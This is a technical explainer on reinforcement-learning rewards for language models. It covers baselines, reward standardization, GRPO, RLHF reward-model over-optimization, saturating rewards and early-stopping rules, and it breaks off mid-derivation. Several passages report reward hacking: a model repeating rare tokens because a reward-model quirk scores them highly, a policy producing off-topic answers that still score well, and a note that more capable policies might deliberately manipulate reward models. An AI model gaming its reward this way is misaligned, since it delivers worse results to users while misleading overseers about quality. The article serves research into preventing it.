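# Rewarding improvement over a policy's own recent behavior versus fixed absolute standards

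## Fixed standards, baselines and moving targets

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots. The scores can come from an absolute standard, which is a rule that gives an output the same score regardless of what the system currently produces. A program that checks the answer to a math problem is one example. Scores can also come from comparison with the system's own recent behavior. A Go program can earn reward by beating an earlier version of itself, and a language model can earn it by giving an answer better than its other answers to the same question. These are called relative rewards, and their standard changes as the system does.

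Distinguishing rewards for improvement from rewards for meeting a fixed standard is harder than it sounds, because most modern training methods compare outputs with one another somewhere in their calculations. Some of these comparisons only make training less noisy, but others replace the goal, occasionally without the designer noticing.

### Policy, reward and update

The policy is the system being trained, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. For a language model, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of producing text $y$ given prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reward $r$ is a single number assigned to an output. No program can directly compute a reward for qualities like helpfulness, so developers train a reward model on human or AI judgments and use its scores as a proxy.

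Developers often also keep a reference policy, a frozen earlier version of the model, and penalize the policy for straying from it. They usually measure the difference with KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of the policy's probability for an output divided by the reference policy's, and averages it over outputs the policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), many developers now turn the penalty off when training on tasks with checkable answers.

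Most of the language-model methods share one update:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make output $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ sets the size and sign of the change, so a positive $A$ makes the output more likely and a negative $A$ makes it less likely. In the simplest version, $A$ is the reward. This works on average but badly in small samples. If all rewards are positive, every sampled output gets pushed up, including the poor ones, and only the size of the push distinguishes good outputs from poor ones.

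The usual remedy is a baseline, a number $b$ subtracted from the reward before the update, so that $A = r - b$. A natural choice for $b$ is the score the policy typically gets, and here the policy's own outputs enter the calculation. There are four main ways to use them:

1. Subtract the mean of their scores.
2. Subtract the mean and also divide by the standard deviation, an operation called standardization. GRPO, a popular method for language models that scores each answer against the model's other answers, does this.
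3. Give reward only to outputs that exceed a threshold set by recent scores.
4. Use an earlier version of the policy as an opponent and reward winning.

Subtracting the mean changes only the noise in the update, provided two conditions hold. The other three methods change what the policy learns to do.

### Why subtracting a baseline does not move the goal

Take a baseline $b$ that does not depend on which output the policy happened to sample. Its contribution to the update, averaged over everything the policy might produce, is

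$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The first step writes out the average as a sum over outputs and uses the rule that the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so the probabilities cancel. Since $b$ is the same for every output, it comes out of the sum. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. Murphy (2025) gives essentially this argument in *Reinforcement Learning*. Intuitively, $b$ pushes every output's probability in the same direction, but the probabilities cannot all rise together because they must sum to one.

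An example with two outputs shows the effect of subtracting a baseline. Suppose the policy picks each output half the time, the rewards are 10 and 11, and a single parameter sets the odds of the better one. The gradient term is then −0.5 for the worse output and +0.5 for the better. With no baseline, sampling the worse output moves the parameter by −5 and sampling the better one moves it by +5.5. The average is +0.25, which is the correct direction, but any single step is mostly noise. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples move the parameter by +0.25, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears.

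The first condition is that $b$ must not depend on the sampled output. The mean score of a group (several outputs sampled for the same prompt) includes each output's own score, which seems to break this condition but has a trivial effect. Lambert shows that subtracting the full mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the *other* outputs, multiplied by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$. With four outputs, every step is three quarters as long and points the same way.

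The second condition is that each output's reward must depend on that output alone. If a designer samples two answers per prompt and adds a bonus when they differ, to encourage variety, both answers receive the same bonus and subtracting the mean removes it completely. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The gradient of the group's total reward counts an output's effect on the rest of its group with weight +1. After mean subtraction in a group of $K$, that weight becomes $-1/(K-1)$, so an output gains by lowering the others' rewards. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two samples per question. Mean subtraction made the model converge on the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 before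 training to 0.49. An estimator with the correct weight reduced the error to 0.08.

The choice of baseline can affect whether training reaches the best policy, even though it changes neither the average update nor which policy is best. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that, contrary to standard optimization theory, noise and the curvature of the objective do not by themselves determine how policy gradient learning unfolds. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examined natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the policy's probabilities change, and found that the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. In this setting, the baseline mainly makes the updates less aggressive, which is enough to let training converge on the best policy.

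### Dividing by the spread

The proof above is about subtraction, and it does not extend to standardization, thresholds or opponents. For standardization, consider two groups of four outputs.

| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.910, 0.911, 0.912, 0.913 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.9115 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1118 | 0.001118 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 |
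| Standardized | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

After standardization, the groups are indistinguishable. Training pushes down an output scoring 0.910 as hard as one scoring 0.10, and reinforces an output scoring 0.913 as strongly as one scoring 0.40. If the scores come from a reward model, gaps of a thousandth may well be model error, but dividing by the standard deviation makes them count as much as gaps of a tenth.

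The two sets of values match exactly. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that multiplying every reward by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $c$ changes the mean from $\mu$ to $a\mu + c$ and the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$, so both changes cancel. Working code often adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) shows that the two sets then agree only up to a positive factor. With a constant of 0.0001, the top value stays at 1.34 in the weak group and falls to 1.23 in the strong one.

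If the policy gets uniformly better or worse, so that every score in the weak group rises by 0.2 or falls by 0.05, the group's last two rows stay the same. Its mean absolute score, however, changes from 0.25 to 0.45 or 0.20. Using raw scores in the update would not necessarily correct a uniform decline, because if every sampled output shares a fault, the sample gives no information about how to avoid it, whatever the baseline. But logging raw scores lets an engineer see the decline, which can't be seen from advantages alone.

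Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards also changes what training optimizes, first by reweighting prompts. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, write the expected update for one prompt as the ordinary gradient divided by that prompt's standard deviation. This changes only the step size on a single prompt, but across many prompts it gives more weight to those whose rewards vary less. When answers are simply right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the new objective as $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The same small increase in success rate then carries about five times as much weight on a prompt the policy solves 1 percent of the time as on one it solves half the time.

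*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, illustrates the effect with eight answers split seven to one and calls the standard deviation of such a group "tiny", which is a slight overstatement. The standard deviation is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so dividing by it raises the lopsided group's weight relative to the even one by a factor of about 1.5. In a larger group split 63 to one, the factor is about four.

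Researchers disagree about whether the reweighting does harm. Lambert points out that without it, questions on which only one or two answers succeed lose influence, and these may be the most worth learning from. Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the spread adapts the step size to the local curvature of each prompt's objective. In their experiments, this beat the alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically detectable difference on a 7-billion-parameter one.

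The case against division is stronger for forecasts, because division can change which answer training favors on a single prompt. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent, the reward is minus the squared error, and a group of forecasts clusters tightly around 0.8. A forecast slightly above the others, by an amount $d$, scores $0.4d$ more than they do if the event happens and $1.6d$ less if it does not. The average difference is $0.7 \times 0.4d - 0.3 \times 1.6d = -0.2d$, so training pulls the forecasts down toward the correct 0.7. But every forecast in the group faces the same outcome, and standardization gives the scores the same spread whether or not the event happens. This makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the average becomes proportional to $0.7 - 0.3$, and training pushes the forecasts up until they reach certainty.

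*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces the bias to these unequal divisors, one for each outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested the effect on the language model GLM-4.5-Air, using pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they standardized rewards. Standardization steadily worsened the model's probabilities under two scoring rules, including the one a given run had not trained on. The accuracy of the model's top pick hardly changed. Most of the damage was overconfidence, as the arithmetic predicts.

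### Thresholds and opponents

If a designer subtracts a recent average from each score and keeps the negative results, the average is a baseline and the proof applies. If the designer discards the negative results, or gives a flat reward for any score above the average, the average becomes a threshold and the objective changes. For example, a policy that always scores 0.60 has a better average than one that scores 0.90 three times in ten and 0.10 otherwise, which averages 0.34. But with a threshold of 0.70, the first policy never earns reward, while the second earns it 30 percent of the time. The objective also keeps shifting because recent scores set the threshold. Once the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.95, an output that scores 0.90 no longer earns reward.

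Using an earlier version of a policy as its opponent is a form of self-play. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) describes self-play in game programs as having some version of the policy in training choose the other player's moves. The rules of the game remain an absolute standard for who won, but training raises the probability of beating one particular opponent, and that quantity changes when the opponent does. Two exact copies of a program each win half the decisive games when they take turns moving first, whether they are beginners or champions. A series of victories over predecessors doesn't guarantee progress either, because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To track progress, developers of game programs can use gating, which promotes a new version only if it beats the current best by a set margin, and Elo ratings, which place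 players on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts the win rate.

### Four things that can go wrong

Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better true quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model improves at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy only approximates the goal.

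Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the reward instead of the intended behavior. In one of Lambert's examples, a model repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

Drift is a gradual change in behavior that the training signal neither encourages nor reflects. For example, a chatbot's answers might all become slightly more formal over thousands of updates while its reward stays level.

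When a reward model is the absolute standard, developers usually decide when to stop training with the help of a held-out measure, a test of quality that isn't used in training. Reward typically keeps rising while the held-out measure peaks and then declines, and the peak is the place to stop. Relative rewards don't provide a rising curve to compare with the held-out measure. Standardized scores average zero at every step, and the win rate against a recent copy stays near one half as long as the two are evenly matched, so the readings can be the same whether the policy is improving, stalled or getting worse.

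## RLHF with a fixed reward model and a fixed reference answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model built from people's judgments. In the version OpenAI described in 2020 and 2022, the reward model, the human-written reference outputs and the reference policy stayed fixed during a training run. For qualities like helpfulness, this is about as close to an absolute standard as language-model training comes. It produced large gains, but it also failed regularly enough that researchers could fit curves to the pattern.

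### Setting zero at human-written outputs

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the researchers trained a reward model $r$ to predict which one they would pick, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

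Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ is the summary the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other summary. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change that difference, so the zero point of a newly trained reward model is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, using the average score of answers written by the labelers as zero.

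The shift makes the scores easier to interpret. The difference between two outputs' scores is the log odds that the higher-scoring one wins a comparison, so an output one point above another has a predicted 73 percent chance of winning, and an output two points above has an 88 percent chance. Because the reference outputs are set at zero, a policy whose average score rises from −0.5 to 0.8 has overtaken the human writers, by the reward model's estimate.

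This reading is safer for averages than for single outputs. The researchers subtracted one constant for the whole dataset, so a score of zero is the average score of the reference outputs, not the score of the reference for a particular prompt. Labelers also never compared answers to different prompts, so the training formula doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 means the same thing on two prompts.

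Subtracting a constant is the simplest baseline, and by the proof in the previous section it doesn't change the average update. It also doesn't change how the reward model ranks outputs, correct the model's mistakes, or cap the reward. The policy gains as much reward by moving from 3 to 4 as by moving from −1 to 0, even though 3 is already far above anything the human writers produced.

### The penalty for leaving a frozen model

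Both projects started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written examples, and used a frozen copy of it as the reference policy. The full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If the policy makes an output about 2.7 times as likely as the frozen copy does, that output costs it $\beta$ points of reward.

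Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimization.

The policy that maximizes this reward gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the frozen copy, and a small one concentrates probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalized to sum to one. So zero-centering the scores doesn't change the optimal policy, even with the penalty included.

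RLHF with a fixed reward model worked well when optimization was moderate. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. In the InstructGPT work, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labelers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, so the policy hadn't merely learned the tastes of the labelers who supplied its training data.

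Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying $\beta$ to change the strength of optimization, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and its scores eventually became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

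### The shape of over-optimization

Mapping this decline in detail would take many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the humans. They used this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They held back a tenth of the labels for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which was not used in the optimization. Because the gold score defines true quality in this setup, they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

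They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits how far each update moves the policy. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. For both, they measured distance from the initial policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. Two short formulas fit the gold scores, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that differ between the methods (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above).

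| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Slope | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

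The peaks follow from setting each slope to zero. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, differentiating $\beta d \log d$ produces an extra $\beta$, so the slope vanishes when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the heights. (A caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-$n$, but that is where the maximum lies, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.)

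Best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own. A developer who overshoots the peak slightly loses little, because the curve is flat near the top.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they checked them up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

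Gao, Schulman and Hilton also asked what kind of error makes the gold score peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for high noise. If noise and gold scores varied equally, half of every proxy gain would be a real gain in the gold score, which would keep rising, so this kind of error wouldn't explain a decline. They mainly suspect that the decline happens because optimization moves outputs away from those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

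Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak farther out. More comparison data also helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance.

The result for the KL penalty is less encouraging. When the researchers varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score achievable at a given distance without measurably raising the gold score. In effect, it worked like early stopping, making the policy halt sooner on the same curve of gold score against distance. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

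PPO itself also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed that this moving restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimization than the explicit penalty for departing from the initial policy, and wrote that they did not know why. This is a passing remark about an indirect effect, so it is only weak evidence against assuming that a fixed reference policy is always safer.

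The experiment used a gold model in place of a person, so it did not measure any gap between what labelers mark as better and what people actually want. The researchers also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

### Later evidence

The rise and fall has also appeared well beyond the original setup. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reused the gold-and-proxy design to study combining several reward models, and it describes this pattern as typical with a single fixed reward model.

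*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve even in methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model to exploit. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality, and the formula $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fit them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

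Other researchers have worked on the reward model. *InfoRM* (2024) trains it to discard information irrelevant to human preferences and uses its internal representations to detect over-optimization during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes theoretically how far a policy should be allowed to move given the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. The original formulas account for this number only implicitly, in their fitted constants. A developer can also retrain the reward model on new outputs, but then the standard is no longer fixed.

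The reward curve is still not sufficient evidence of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that even when the reward-model score is high, developers must also test the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### A reward that saturates above the reference

Zero-centering makes it possible to see when a policy has passed the reference, but the reward for going further never shrinks. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, changed that with a method called Preference as Reward:

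$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big) .$$

The frozen initial model generates the reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt the policy answers, which avoids comparing scores across prompts. Because of how reward models are trained, the result is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the policy's answer to the reference.

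Subtracting the reference score would, on its own, just be another baseline, but passing the difference through a sigmoid changes the objective. An answer that ties with the reference earns 0.5. Raising its score by one point adds 0.23 to the reward, but going from four points above the reference to five adds only 0.01. The reward can never exceed one, so once the policy is well ahead of the frozen model, it gains little by raising the score further. This depends on the reference staying fixed. If the reference improved along with the policy, the difference would keep returning to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the incentive to raise the score would stay strong.

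Fu and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the reward to saturate. Very large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and uses to compute the baseline. The reward model is also least reliable when its scores are high. Its estimated preference for the policy's answers tracked the win rate given by an outside judge up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. The sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is still 64 percent of its maximum, so the method slows the policy's advance into the unreliable region but doesn't prevent it.

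In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, with PPO for one pass through the training data. The table shows how often each trained model beat the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the initial model |
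|---|---|
| Raw reward-model score | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score made the model much worse. It won only about 0.1 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. In a related run on different data, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a Las Vegas trip, and the policy wrote at length about Caribbean beaches without comparing the prices.

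The clipped reward failed even though it has a ceiling. That ceiling sits one standard deviation above the running mean, so it rises as the policy's scores rise. In a separate test, the researchers capped the reward at a fixed value, and this did reduce reward hacking. The contrast is suggestive at best, because the runs were not designed to isolate fixed from moving ceilings. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also did well, despite using moving quantities. A running range can only widen, so each further point of raw score adds less reward, which may have acted like saturation. In a second pass through the data, the win rate of this rescaling method fell, while that of Preference as Reward stayed high.

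The method's advantage is narrower than it appears in the table. Fu and colleagues report that it does little to improve the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training). It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so exactly when training stops matters less. They propose stopping when the shaped reward levels off, since the win rate was still high at that point in their experiments. This rule calls for some caution, because a reward that cannot exceed one must level off eventually, whether or not quality has held up.

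Results on other models were mixed. PPO with raw scores collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not on Qwen3-4B-Base, and Preference as Reward prevented both collapses. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than Preference as Reward, with win rates of about 84 versus 81 percent. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate declined under both rewards, but less under Preference as Reward.

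### Stopping at a reward threshold

If true quality peaks at a particular reward, a developer can find that reward and train the policy to reach it but not exceed it. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this reward the proxy point and studies training on two rewards at once. The two are usually added with fixed weights, which makes it difficult to decide when to stop, because one reward may pass its proxy point while the other is still useful.

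They used a small test case in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reference line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used a separate average of text-quality and diversity metrics in place of human evaluation. When they maximized either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. The best combination of reward values also differed from the two values at which the score had peaked separately, because the rewards are correlated.

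The most successful version of their method reverses the usual roles. Staying close to the initial policy becomes the goal, and reaching the thresholds becomes a condition:

$$\max_\pi \; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) = \theta_i \text{ for each reward } i ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $v_i$ the policy's expected value on reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ the threshold. During training, each reward has a weight that adjusts automatically. If the policy is below the threshold, the weight grows and training pushes the reward up. If the policy overshoots, the weight falls and can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down. Unlike a threshold set by recent scores, these targets do not rise when the policy improves.

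This version finished with a higher evaluation score than ordinary PPO with weights tuned over the same number of preliminary runs. It also stayed more stable when trained three times as long. The thresholds had to be fairly accurate, though. Setting them 10 percent too low gave faster early progress but a lower final plateau, and 10 percent too high brought back over-optimization.

Finding the thresholds is the computationally intensive part, since it took ten preliminary runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried finding them within a single, longer run by repeatedly proposing thresholds, training to reach them and checking the evaluation score. This saved a lot of computation but sometimes settled on a local optimum, and they note that with only two rewards the search had a good chance of starting near a reasonable answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported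 Regularization* (2025) adapted the approach to a single learned reward model, again locating the proxy point by training without a KL penalty and tracking a gold model's score. All of these methods need a measure of true quality to find where the proxy stops working.

### Early stopping with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that requires a limit on how wrong the proxy reward can be, but doesn't require measuring true reward during training. They worked with small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, in which they could compute true reward exactly. Across many sampled pairs of true and proxy rewards, they found over-optimization, where true reward rises and then falls, in 19.3 percent of experiments.

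Their explanation is geometric. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. This list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. As long as the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, true reward rises too. But eventually the point hits a face of the shape and has to slide along it, and the new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's. If it is, true reward falls while proxy reward still rises. The proxy is equally accurate throughout, so this differs from the explanation Gao, Schulman and Hilton favored, in which a reward model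 becomes less reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, and training is currently moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the movement, and it begins to fall when this exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the rate at which proxy reward is rising, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate, a developer can compute it without knowing the true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as

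$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert ,$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, counting only directions in which a policy can move. If the proxy could be off by 30 degrees, training should stop when progress drops below half its maximum rate. With a limit of 10 degrees, it can continue until progress drops below about 17 percent.

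The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, as the theorem guarantees. But it also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to stop when *any* true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

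Applying the stopping rule to a language model would be much harder. The rule depends on the distance between lists of action frequencies, which a developer could only estimate by sampling, and the researchers warn that such estimates may be expensive and noisy. The guarantee also depends entirely on $\theta$. If the proxy is further from the true reward than the developer assumed, the policy can in the worst case deteriorate as much as it would have with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of data used to build the proxy, or by evaluating the true reward directly with expert judgment.

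## GRPO: scoring each answer against the model's other answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores an answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers the same policy gave to the same prompt. DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. It became widely known in 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

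The rewards can still come from an absolute standard, such as a program that marks math answers 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The trainer compares the answers afterwards, when it turns rewards into advantages.

In 2026, Ge and colleagues called GRPO the de facto standard for training language models to reason. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) fits ten published methods into one GRPO-style formula, including the version used to train DeepSeek's V3.2 model. Researchers also use GRPO outside text-only reasoning, to train models that answer questions about videos in *Video-ToC* (2026) and to train recommender systems in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).

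### From a group of answers to an update

For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of $G$ answers from the current policy, often eight or sixteen, and scores them to get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then standardizes the rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

$\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, so training lowers the probability of a sound step in a wrong answer along with that of the mistake.

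The rest of the method comes mostly from PPO. The trainer can take several gradient steps on one group, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set fraction. The original version also includes a KL penalty.

GRPO drops PPO's critic, which saves training a second network, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. *What Broke & Why* argues that this baseline is also better, because all the answers in a group are to the same question. Comparing them cancels out the question's difficulty, which a critic would have to estimate and could get wrong.

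When a group has only two answers, the smallest possible number, standardization discards the size of the gap between their rewards. The better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO then amounts to learning from pairwise comparisons, even if the reward is a detailed numerical score.

### Seven right out of eight

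Suppose the policy answers a math problem eight times and gets it right seven times. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125} \approx 0.331$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.125/0.331 \approx 0.38$, and the wrong one gets $-0.875/0.331 \approx -2.65$. (Some code divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the variance, which gives 0.35 and −2.47.)

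| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Strength of update | Strength without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns come from an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update always points from the group's wrong answers toward its right ones, and its strength is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the strength is the standard deviation squared.

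If the policy gets all eight answers right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, even though every answer earned the maximum reward. The group also contributes nothing if all eight answers are wrong.

### Why the objective is an arcsine

Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. As the group grows, its mean reward approaches $p$ and its standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the average update becomes

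$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

The $-p$ in the numerator is a baseline and averages out. What remains of the numerator is the gradient of the success rate, which the denominator rescales. To find the quantity that has this gradient, differentiate $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$:

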